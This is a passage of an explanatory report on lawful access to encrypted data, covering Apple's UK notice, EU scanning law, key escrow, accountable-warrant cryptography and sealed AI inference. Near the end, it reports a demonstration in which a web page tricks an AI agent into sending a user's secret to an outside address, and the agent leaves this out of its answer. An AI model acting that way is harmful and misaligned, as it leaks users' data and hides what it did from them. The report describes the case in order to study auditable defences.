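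Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. The demand had angered the US government because it covered Americans' data, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued another notice in September, covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed.

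Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. Liberty and Privacy International, which had brought their own case, learned of it from a tribunal order, according to Liberty (2026). The judges heard arguments about secrecy in September. By then, according to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), US Congress members Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson had complained that the British government let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

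That judgment, on 19 November, confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The judges held that admitting this would not tell adversaries anything they could not find elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The text of the notice is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell why the government wanted another one seven months after Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection. The tribunal expects to consider whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027. Customers outside the UK could still turn on the feature on 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

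The government argues that judges can authorise searches of homes, cars and parcels, and that "the online world is no different". It says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help, and that elected governments, not company boards, should make such decisions. The comparison has some force, but searching a house does not require every builder to give the council a spare key. Apple argues that any special means of access would also attract criminals and hostile states. The next section examines whether engineers can build one that only authorised officials can use.

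### Podchasov v. Russia

The British tribunal will have a European precedent to consider. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without weakening them for all users. Russian courts fined it and later ordered internet providers to block the app. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

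In February 2024 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Podchasov's right to private life. It reasoned that if a company can decrypt six people's messages only by weakening encryption for all its users, requiring it to do so interferes with the privacy of millions who are not suspected of anything. The court held that this was out of proportion to the aim of catching the six. It also objected to Russian rules that made companies store the contents of everyone's messages for six months and metadata for a year, with too few safeguards on the security services' access.

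The ruling does not prohibit police from hacking a suspect's phone, and the court mentioned ways to investigate that leave encryption intact. It also may not settle Apple's case. The British government could argue that Apple is free to encrypt backups as long as it keeps a key, as it does by default for most customers. Apple could reply that this removes end-to-end encryption altogether and affects innocent users in the same way.

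Russia had left the European human rights system in 2022, so the court had no practical means of making it comply. The judgment matters more in the other member countries, including Britain, where courts must take it into account. Outside the system, India can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, without revealing its content, and China requires companies to help its security services decrypt data, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

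### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have compelled services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call it "Chat Control". Because providers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, they would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption, which is called client-side scanning. This would leave the encryption itself intact, but in 2021 a group of security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounted to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

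Supporters of scanning private messages for child sexual abuse images point out that most of these images circulate privately and that scanning leads police to victims. Software can match a picture against a database of confirmed abuse images without anyone reading other messages. Detecting new images or adults grooming children is harder, because a classifier has to assess unfamiliar material and may flag family photographs. Whoever controls the database or classifier could also extend it to other material, such as banned political images, and users could not easily tell.

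*EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) reports that EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025. Debate then turned to a temporary law that let providers scan voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the law expired on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director had expressed grave concern about the loss.

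In July the EU restored voluntary scanning until April 2028. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) adds an exception for communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning too, since that takes place just before encryption. Lawmakers can remove this legal protection for encryption when the rules come up for renewal.

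Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law as well, but they still disagree about unencrypted ones. At least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance. The next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December 2026, and no deal is final until all the institutions accept the whole text.

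### When the mathematics changes

Signal's users rely on the difficulty of a mathematical problem rather than on a promise from Signal not to read their messages. Nobody has proved that the problems underlying the key exchanges in common use are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on these exchanges because many capable people have tried and failed to break them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so users cannot tell which products are affected. Newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers,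 do not have these flaws, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up the same move. Apple was one of eight companies that publicly supported a faster switch (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Signal and iMessage had already begun switching, and now combine an older key exchange with a quantum-resistant one, so an attacker would have to break both.

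Changing keys frequently limits what a thief can read with one stolen key, but it does not protect against a flaw of this sort. An eavesdropper who had recorded every key exchange and could solve the underlying problem would recover each key in turn. An agency that has stored encrypted messages for years could read them if it learned how to break the system that protected them, and upgrading the encryption today would protect only later messages.

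The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. This gave officials time to protect their own systems. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, and it now knows things about the limits of encryption that the people who rely on it don't.

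## Systems built to open only for authorised access

Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to build systems that open only for officials with legal permission. Officials are normally trusted to get a warrant before they search. These systems would check for the warrant, turning a legal limit into a technical one. Designs that let authorised officials read otherwise encrypted data are known generally as exceptional access.

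### Clipper and key escrow

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but allowed the government to decrypt them. Every chip contained its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order would collect both halves, decrypt the block and use the key inside to decrypt the call. Engineers call this key escrow, because a trusted body holds a spare key and releases it only on legal authority.

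Callers could defeat the design even if the agencies were honest. A Clipper phone accepted a call only if the block passed a check with 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The government's strong cipher would still encrypt the call, but police who unlocked the block would find nonsense.

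After Clipper failed, governments kept asking companies to deposit keys with trusted third parties. The US government gave up in 2000 under pressure from industry and some of its allies, according to *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The FBI had warned in 1992 that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40 per cent of wiretaps. Its prediction had still not come true in 2025.

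### Wiretaps built into the phone network

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone carriers to design their networks so that police with a court order can tap a call or see who called whom. The privacy group EPIC (2025) points out that the act also forbids interception without legal authority. The carrier's own equipment can read most phone calls as they pass through, so it can send a copy to the police without a spare key. Carriers do not have to decrypt what their customers have encrypted themselves, so the act does little to open messages on Signal or WhatsApp.

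Other countries built similar features into their networks, and in Greece outsiders used them. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in three of Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. It tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, and peace activists, and sent copies of the calls to mobile phones the intruders had registered.

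*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains how intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, supplied this software in two parts. One program inside the exchange copied the calls. A separate management program let operators enter each court-ordered tap and kept a list of them, so an auditor could look for taps in the exchange that nobody had requested. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying program without the management program. The intruders could therefore copy calls on a system that had no list of authorised taps for an auditor to check against.

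Buying the management program might not have helped, because the intruders' software bypassed it and hid the tapped numbers in its own memory. The software also altered the command that lists active programs to hide itself from technicians. The tapping was found only because undelivered text messages led Vodafone to ask Ericsson for help. Vodafone removed the software at once, which probably warned the intruders, and a later upgrade erased the access logs on two servers. The Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a news report listed by Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking.

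American carriers had a larger breach twenty years later. Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into at least nine of them and breached several companies' "lawful intercept" systems, which hold police wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information that police had requested under court orders, and obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had found.

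Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against CALEA than it first appears. A senior FBI official said that the intercept systems were only one of several targets and that the hackers had "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that they used stolen login details and old flaws in Cisco equipment. Hackers with that much control of a carrier could have taken call records without touching the wiretap system. Officials also advised carriers to make more use of encryption, Fortune (2024) reported. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

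Hackers also attack police systems. In February 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and in March the Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system held records of whom surveillance targets had contacted and personal details of people under investigation, and describes the hackers as linked to China.

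### The case against exceptional access

*Keys under doormats* is the best-known statement of the technical objections. Its fifteen authors include Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, and many of them had studied key escrow together in 1997. They argue that building in access for the police would make everyone less secure, though they do not dispute that police with a proper warrant should be able to search.

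Exceptional access would require somebody to keep a working key, which would undo the protection that messaging apps gain by deleting old keys. It would also add complicated features to products from hundreds of thousands of developers. Police would use these features in secret, making flaws harder to find. Whoever held the keys would attract the most capable attackers. Abelson and colleagues note that Chinese hackers had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. Engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, but police want access too quickly for that.

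"Keys Under Doormats" argues that legal jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving police access to encrypted messages. If a British company's app must give British police access, China can demand the same for its own police, and someone would have to decide which countries' courts to trust.

The paper addressed politicians' general demands because officials had not published a design to test. It therefore gives strong reasons to expect any design to fail, but cannot show that every future design will.

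### What supporters reply

James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that the bureau wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. He argued that it was safer for companies to plan for interception while designing a product than to improvise when the police arrived. In a later joint statement, reproduced in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026), the US and other governments said they supported strong encryption but wanted companies to provide content "in a readable and usable format" to authorised officials. In these statements, neither Comey nor the governments explained how companies could do this safely.

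Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, argues that giving police an official way to read encrypted messages, with safeguards against undetected mass surveillance, might do less harm than the alternatives. Police who cannot read these messages already hack phones through undisclosed flaws, or press for "ghost" access, in which the provider secretly adds an officer to a private conversation. Outsiders cannot check whether police use these methods lawfully. The comparison is fair, though police who had an official way in would not necessarily give up hacking.

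Supporters also point out that companies already protect very valuable keys, such as the ones that sign software updates. However, a thief who uses a stolen signing key tends to leave evidence, such as a forged certificate or a malicious program, whereas one with a stolen decryption key can read messages for years without leaving a trace.

Authorised access is an easier problem for locked phones than for messages, because police must have the phone in their hands. For this reason, a working group of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concentrated on phones after finding no reasonably promising approach for messages in transit. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) summarises a scheme in which each phone stores its own master key in a form that only the manufacturer can unlock. The manufacturer would help police with one phone at a time, and the scheme has safeguards against mass unlocking.

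### Splitting a key between a judge, an agency and an auditor

Clipper divided each key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a more flexible method in 1979. The designer chooses how many holders must cooperate to recover the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The simplest version relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

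Suppose the key to a set of records is 20. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, 13, and calculates 20 + 13x for each holder, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 29.

| Holder | x | 20 + 13x | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 33 | 4 |
| Agency | 2 | 46 | 17 |
| Auditor | 3 | 59 | 1 |

If the key is S and the slope is a, the judge holds S + a, the agency S + 2a and the auditor S + 3a. Doubling the judge's share and subtracting the agency's leaves S. The result is (2 × 4) − 17 = −9, and adding 29 gives 20. The agency and the auditor can calculate (3 × 17) − (2 × 1) = 49, and subtracting 29 gives 20. The judge and the auditor can calculate (3 × 4) − 1 = 11, which equals 2S. Adding 29 gives 40, and half of that is 20.

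From their own share, the judge learns only that S + a leaves a remainder of 4. Every possible key from 0 to 28 fits some slope, so the share rules out none of them.

In this arrangement, the agency and the auditor could leave out the judge. To require all three, the dealer adds an x² term, because it takes three points to determine the resulting curve. But if everyone must agree, one unreachable holder can block access. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief and is out of reach 5 per cent of the time.

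| Who must cooperate | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is available when needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 95% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.01% | 85.7% |

Requiring any two of three key holders to agree is safer and more reliable than relying on a single holder, which weakens the objection that police need access too quickly for a split key. But these figures are valid only if the holders fail independently. If all three run the same faulty software, or one president can dismiss them all, splitting the key adds much less protection.

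If the holders rebuild the key to decrypt a record, anyone who sees the key can copy it and use it again. In newer systems, each holder does part of the decryption with its own share of the key. Combining the parts reveals the record without anyone seeing the whole key.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

If two of the three holders conspire, the arithmetic leaves no evidence of it, so designers add a public log in which any later change is obvious. Each entry in the log has a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy rule might multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the new entry and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, entries of 12, 7 and 30 then produce the fingerprints 12, 30 and 39. If somebody changes the 7 to an 8, the fingerprints become 12, 31 and 49, and anyone who wrote down the 39 can tell that the log has changed.

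Real logs compute the fingerprint of a list with a function for which nobody knows how to find a second list with the same fingerprint. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers have to compare the fingerprints of the versions they see. Web browsers already rely on public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A similar log for judges would expose a certificate for a judge who does not exist, because the certificate would have to appear where other judges could see it.

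*VAMS* (2018) proposed a log of this type for British police requests for phone and internet metadata, which featured in 95 per cent of serious and organised crime cases. At that time, no outsider reviewed a request before the police made it, and inspectors could read the stored reasons only afterwards.

### Proving that a secret search followed the rules

American courts have a similar problem. Judges who order a company to hand over a customer's data often seal the order and forbid the company to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts, but the public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

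*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger for secret court orders. When a judge signs an order, the court posts a commitment, which is a value computed from the order and a random number. Nobody can read the order from the commitment, and the judge cannot later substitute a different order. The court also posts the date on which secrecy ends. After that date the judge can publish the order and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they match the commitment.

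The agency then posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof might show that the email address in the request matches the one in the judge's order. An agency that had added an extra address could not produce a valid proof. The company also posts a commitment and a proof for the data it hands over.

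Judges can also publish totals without showing their own figures to one another. Suppose one judge issued 4 orders and another issued 7. The first splits the 4 into 9, 15 and −20 and sends one number to each of three servers. The second does the same with the 7, using 3, −6 and 10. The servers' sums are 12, 9 and −10, which add up to the total of 11 orders, although no server has seen either judge's figure. The design has twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court and one for Washington, and the figures stay secret as long as one server is honest. In a simulation, adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a threshold was much slower, but still practical for a twice-yearly report.

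The proofs allow for dishonest agencies and companies but assume that courts follow the procedure. They also cannot force anyone to make an entry. A company can report an agency's request that does not match the ledger, but if the two collude and post nothing, the ledger will have no record of the request. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to trial judges, who should check for a matching entry before accepting evidence. This would do little to restrain intelligence agencies, which rarely present in court what they collect.

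In a district with few surveillance orders, a new ledger entry might also warn a gang that the police are listening. The paper therefore suggests letting judges sign without revealing which court in a larger group they belong to.

### Warrants that work only after publication

That ledger covers data that a company can already read. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) examines whether the same accountability could work for end-to-end encrypted messages. In its design, the police can't use a warrant to decrypt messages until they have published a notice about the warrant.

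The designers first set public rules for which warrants the system will accept, what the police must publish about each one, and how to tell whether a warrant covers a given message. A rule might cap the total number of targets. After a judge approves a warrant, the police activate it by posting the required details and a proof that it obeys the rules.

Each message contains two encrypted versions of its text. The recipient's key opens one. The sender's app prepares the other using the latest police notice, so that the police can read it only if an active warrant covers the message. Otherwise, their version reveals nothing. Someone who stole the police's secrets could read only messages that a published warrant already covered, which avoids the main danger of key escrow.

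The security proof holds even if the police and the judge are both dishonest. They could approve a baseless warrant, but they could not use it without publishing the notice or breaking the public rules. The proof assumes an honest initial setup and a ledger that shows everyone the same entries. The system can't stop two criminals from encrypting a message with another program before sending it. Who acts as judge is a political question, since each government would want its own courts in that role.

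This version works only for messages sent after the police activate a warrant, but investigators often want older messages, such as after a terrorist attack. The paper proves that any system with the same safeguards for past messages would amount to a form of extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone who can prove a particular fact can open it. Here, the fact would be that a valid warrant appears on the ledger. Cryptographers think a version that works for every kind of fact is unlikely to exist, though there are candidates for some special kinds. Green and colleagues therefore suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. They say they are testing what is possible, not proposing a system for real use.

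Researchers have continued to develop such designs. *Seldom* (2024) describes an anonymity network that can identify selected users for the police. It requires that an agency can lose this power for abusing it, and that users can see when this happens.

### A search system for personal records

These methods suit government databases better than private messages, because the government already holds the records and nobody has to weaken anyone's encryption. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) sets out the principle that the procedure should be public even when the details of an investigation are secret. That principle would apply to an agency that uses an AI model to search tax, travel and phone records.

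1. The system encrypts each person's records with a separate key. A judge, the agency and an outside auditor hold shares of every key.
2. An investigator writes a request that states whose records to open, which ones, and why.
3. A judge reviews the request and signs it digitally.
4. The system posts a commitment to the request on a public log, with the number of people it covers and the date on which secrecy ends.
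5. The key holders check the signature and the log entry, and each does part of the decryption. The model receives only the records that the request covers.
6. When secrecy ends, the court publishes the request or tells the people concerned.

The system should control access to the records rather than to the model. If an investigator asks a model which people visited both Chicago and Miami last month, answering that one question could mean reading the travel records of a million people. Logging each record opened, rather than just the question, would let the judge see that number before signing. For narrow questions like this one, cryptographers have also designed ways to find the names that two lists share without revealing the rest.

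The system would have stopped or exposed several of the abuses described earlier, though not all of them.

| Past breach | What the system would have done |
|---|---|
| FBI staff used a filter that did not log searches | Blocked it, because unlogged requests open no records |
| The NSA checked call records against thousands of unapproved numbers | Blocked it, because those numbers had no signed approval |
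| The FISA Court secretly approved bulk collection of phone records | Allowed it, but the log would have shown that an order covered millions of people |
| The IRS sent ICE about 47,000 addresses | Blocked it if the judge and auditor refused to help |
| San Francisco police asked other forces to run face searches | Nothing, because the searches ran on other forces' systems |

It would also have caught a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016. According to Frankle and colleagues, the prosecutor had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A judge's digital signature would have been much harder to forge.

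A request with a false reason would get through more easily. If an investigator writes that a former partner is suspected of smuggling, the judge may believe it, and every signature and log entry will be valid. Auditors could investigate a random sample of requests afterwards. If they examined 5 per cent and always recognised a lie, someone who made 50 false requests would have about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection, but someone who made only one would have a 95 per cent chance.

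Colluding key holders are a harder problem. With any two of three shares, the agency and the auditor could open records without a judge's signature or a log entry, because decryption requires only the shares. The design by Green and colleagues ties decryption to publication, but only for data encrypted after a warrant. A records database is full of older data, so the system depends on at least two of the holders being honest. Choosing holders who answer to different branches of government would help more than better cryptography.

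Approvals might also become a formality. Spending 20 minutes on each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025 would have taken about 2,470 hours, which one or two full-time judges could manage. But an AI agent can generate thousands of requests in an afternoon, and judges would then have to delay investigations or approve requests in batches. A monthly cap on how many people's records an agency may open, like the public rules in the messaging design, would keep the workload manageable.

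The system also loses control of information once it has decrypted it. A model might summarise a thousand people's records for a lawful investigation, and an official could search the saved summary a year later without creating a new log entry. Hackers could also avoid the log by stealing records that the agency kept unencrypted elsewhere. In November 2026 the FBI was reportedly investigating a breach of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). An agency could keep a second copy of its own records to avoid the log, and the public log would still look normal.

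## Sealed computing for AI services

The search system in the previous section loses control of a record after decrypting it for a model to read. Commercial AI services have the same problem with their customers' prompts. End-to-end encryption protects a message from a company that only delivers it, but an AI company's machines have to read a prompt to answer it. A company that can read a prompt can also store it, leak it or give it to the police.

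Sealed computing is designed to let a server process a prompt without revealing the prompt to the server's owner. The processing happens inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents the owner is not meant to be able to read or change. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, so an administrator who inspects it sees only scrambled data. The hardware also provides remote attestation, a signed statement that lets outsiders, such as customers, verify which software is running.

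### How a phone checks a server

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks whether a server is trustworthy.

1. Each server's chip has a unique secret from the time of manufacture. After inspecting the server, Apple issues a certificate for keys based on that secret.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement. Any change to the software changes the measurement.
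3. The chip signs the measurement together with a public key, whose private half cannot leave the chip.
4. The iPhone checks the signature against the certificate and looks for the measurement in a public log, from which Apple cannot remove entries without detection.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only a server holding the private key can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

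The chip has to sign the public key as well as the measurement. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine server's statement, substitute its own key and read the prompt. WhatsApp's system also requires the statement to include a random number that the phone has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old statement.

These checks are useful only if the approved software protects the prompt. Apple says its servers delete each prompt after answering it, and have no general-purpose logging and no remote access for administrators, even in an emergency. They also generate a new random storage key at every restart, which makes any data left in storage unreadable. Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can look for anything that would keep or send out prompts.

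Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few servers, and tries to stop the attacker from targeting a particular person. An outside company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. Suppose there were 10,000 servers and each request was encrypted for ten chosen at random. Someone who controlled one server could open 0.1 per cent of requests, without knowing in advance whose they were. To have a 50 per cent chance of opening a particular person's next request, the attacker would need about 670 servers.

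In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, iPhones will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware involved.

### WhatsApp, Google and confidential GPUs

WhatsApp uses sealed computing to summarise unread messages and suggest replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that the service runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 chips. Another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log of approved software. The log lacks the linked fingerprints that would expose a later change, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

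Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but not its models or system prompts, the standing instructions it gives those models. It logs fingerprints of the models and prompts, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but cannot read the new one. Meta acknowledges that sealed computing offers different guarantees from end-to-end encryption. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue for the EFF that sealed computing has not resolved the conflict between secure messaging and AI.

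Google's version let outsiders check less when it launched. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which AMD processors receive each request and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, run the model. The phone checks the first server, and Google's servers check one another against values that Google holds internally. Google publishes fingerprints of its programs and has commissioned an outside audit, but as of November 2025 it had not yet let experts inspect the attestation evidence themselves, though it planned to.

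Other AI companies can build similar services with confidential GPUs, AI chips that have a sealed mode. The main processor checks a signed statement from the GPU before sending it any data, and then encrypts the traffic between them. But Meta notes that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its memory or its links to other H100s, and that Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

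Businesses can already buy some AI services that use sealed computing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells one and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it does not leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OpenAI began testing its own with a few customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large cloud platforms for running models, let customers request sealed processing directly.

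### What a court order could reach

An AI provider can hand over only the data it has. Many AI companies keep prompts to detect misuse, and Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days' retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI offers some businesses a zero-retention service. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for misuse across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. The customer stores the prompts, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores them.

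The companies' descriptions suggest the following results if a court demanded one person's data without requiring any change to the software.

| Service | What the provider could hand over | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Operational statistics and, for photographs it has authenticated, some photo and device identifiers | Prompts and answers |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | The contacts and message records that WhatsApp already has | The messages a user asked it to summarise, and the summaries |
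| Google Private AI Compute | Anonymous statistics, and perhaps evidence that a device had used the service | Prompts and answers |
| OpenAI with zero retention | Safety alerts, and images that its software flags as possible child abuse | Other prompts and answers |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for businesses | Up to 30 days of prompts | Prompts it has deleted |

Police could still find a conversation on the user's phone, or serve an order on a business that keeps its own copy. A relay company might also be able to confirm that someone's internet address had connected to the service, though not what the person asked.

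### Chip makers and compelled updates

A customer who trusts a sealed machine has to trust the company that made its chip. WhatsApp accepts a server because a chain of certificates leads back to a key that AMD controls. Anyone who could sign with that key could certify a fake chip that let its owner see all the data it processed. AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Apple are all American, so the US government is best placed to demand that they certify such a chip. Apple partly addresses this risk in Google's data centres by requiring proof from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. On its own servers, Apple makes the chip, the server software and the phone software that checks them.

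A government could also order a provider to change its software. If a British technical capability notice required Apple to keep prompts, Apple could approve and log a new version that did so, and iPhones would accept it. The log would record that the software had changed but not what the change did. Companies also update these systems so often that one more entry would attract little attention. Meta, for example, releases a new base system every week. Researchers would have to find the change in the published software, and Apple could take up to 90 days to publish it.

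Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested whether a server could pass such checks while keeping its users' data. They built a simplified model of Apple's system for authenticating photographs, which sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute. One version of their program only processed the image, while another also saved about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind used to train AI models. Both versions passed the same checks on 27 photographs and returned identical pictures. From the saved data, Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image the program had used, almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's real servers or claim that Apple keeps photographs. Their model also did not include researchers who might have inspected the second program and reported that it saved data.

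*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's sealed computing, makes the same distinction, calling a measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". A valid signature also does not rule out an attack on the software after it starts.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes making any disclosure visible to the user. Its system, CORDE, lets data leave the sealed machine only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. In one demonstration, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent did not mention this in its answer, but the user could see it in the log. On an NVIDIA H100, the extra step slowed a set of agent tasks by 0.44 per cent.

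CORDE would show users what a provider had given to the police, unless the provider replaced the software. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid anything users could detect, because it would damage their reputation. That is reasonable for a company acting in its own interest, but a company under a secret court order may have no choice. The government might also find it easier to make the company withdraw the service, as Apple did with its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain.

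### Attacks by people who can reach the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest sealed processors from Intel and AMD. SC Media reported that they extracted secret keys using cheap, widely available electronics. An attacker with the keys that sign attestations can make an unprotected machine look sealed. NVIDIA's sealed mode depends on those processors, so the attack also defeated its attestation. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke systems with an older type of memory.

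The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans to address the attack because its product is not meant to protect against physical tampering. Intel also said that such tampering was outside the scope of its protection. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The makers' position is defensible when a customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre from a company with a reputation to lose, but it does not address the case where the machine's owner is the attacker.

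A company that uses sealed hardware can still be careless. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore reported planting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One of the three apparently runs only sealed machines, although sealed providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. Three companies are too few to show that sealed providers are worse than others.

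### When the government owns the machine

Governments often run AI models on their own machines, especially for classified work. Sealed computing can then protect an agency's data from its own staff, such as a system administrator, Federal News Network's (2026) example of an insider threat. By itself, it doesn't protect the people whose records the agency holds from the agency, which is both the customer and the owner of the machines. To limit the agency, someone outside it has to do the checking that the iPhone does in Apple's system.

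A court or oversight board could approve a particular model and its filters and record their measurements. For each job, the agency's machine would sign a statement containing the measurement and fingerprints of the input and output. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing the records, that the agency had used the approved model. If the government had secretly retrained a law-following model to obey every order, its measurement would not match the approved one.

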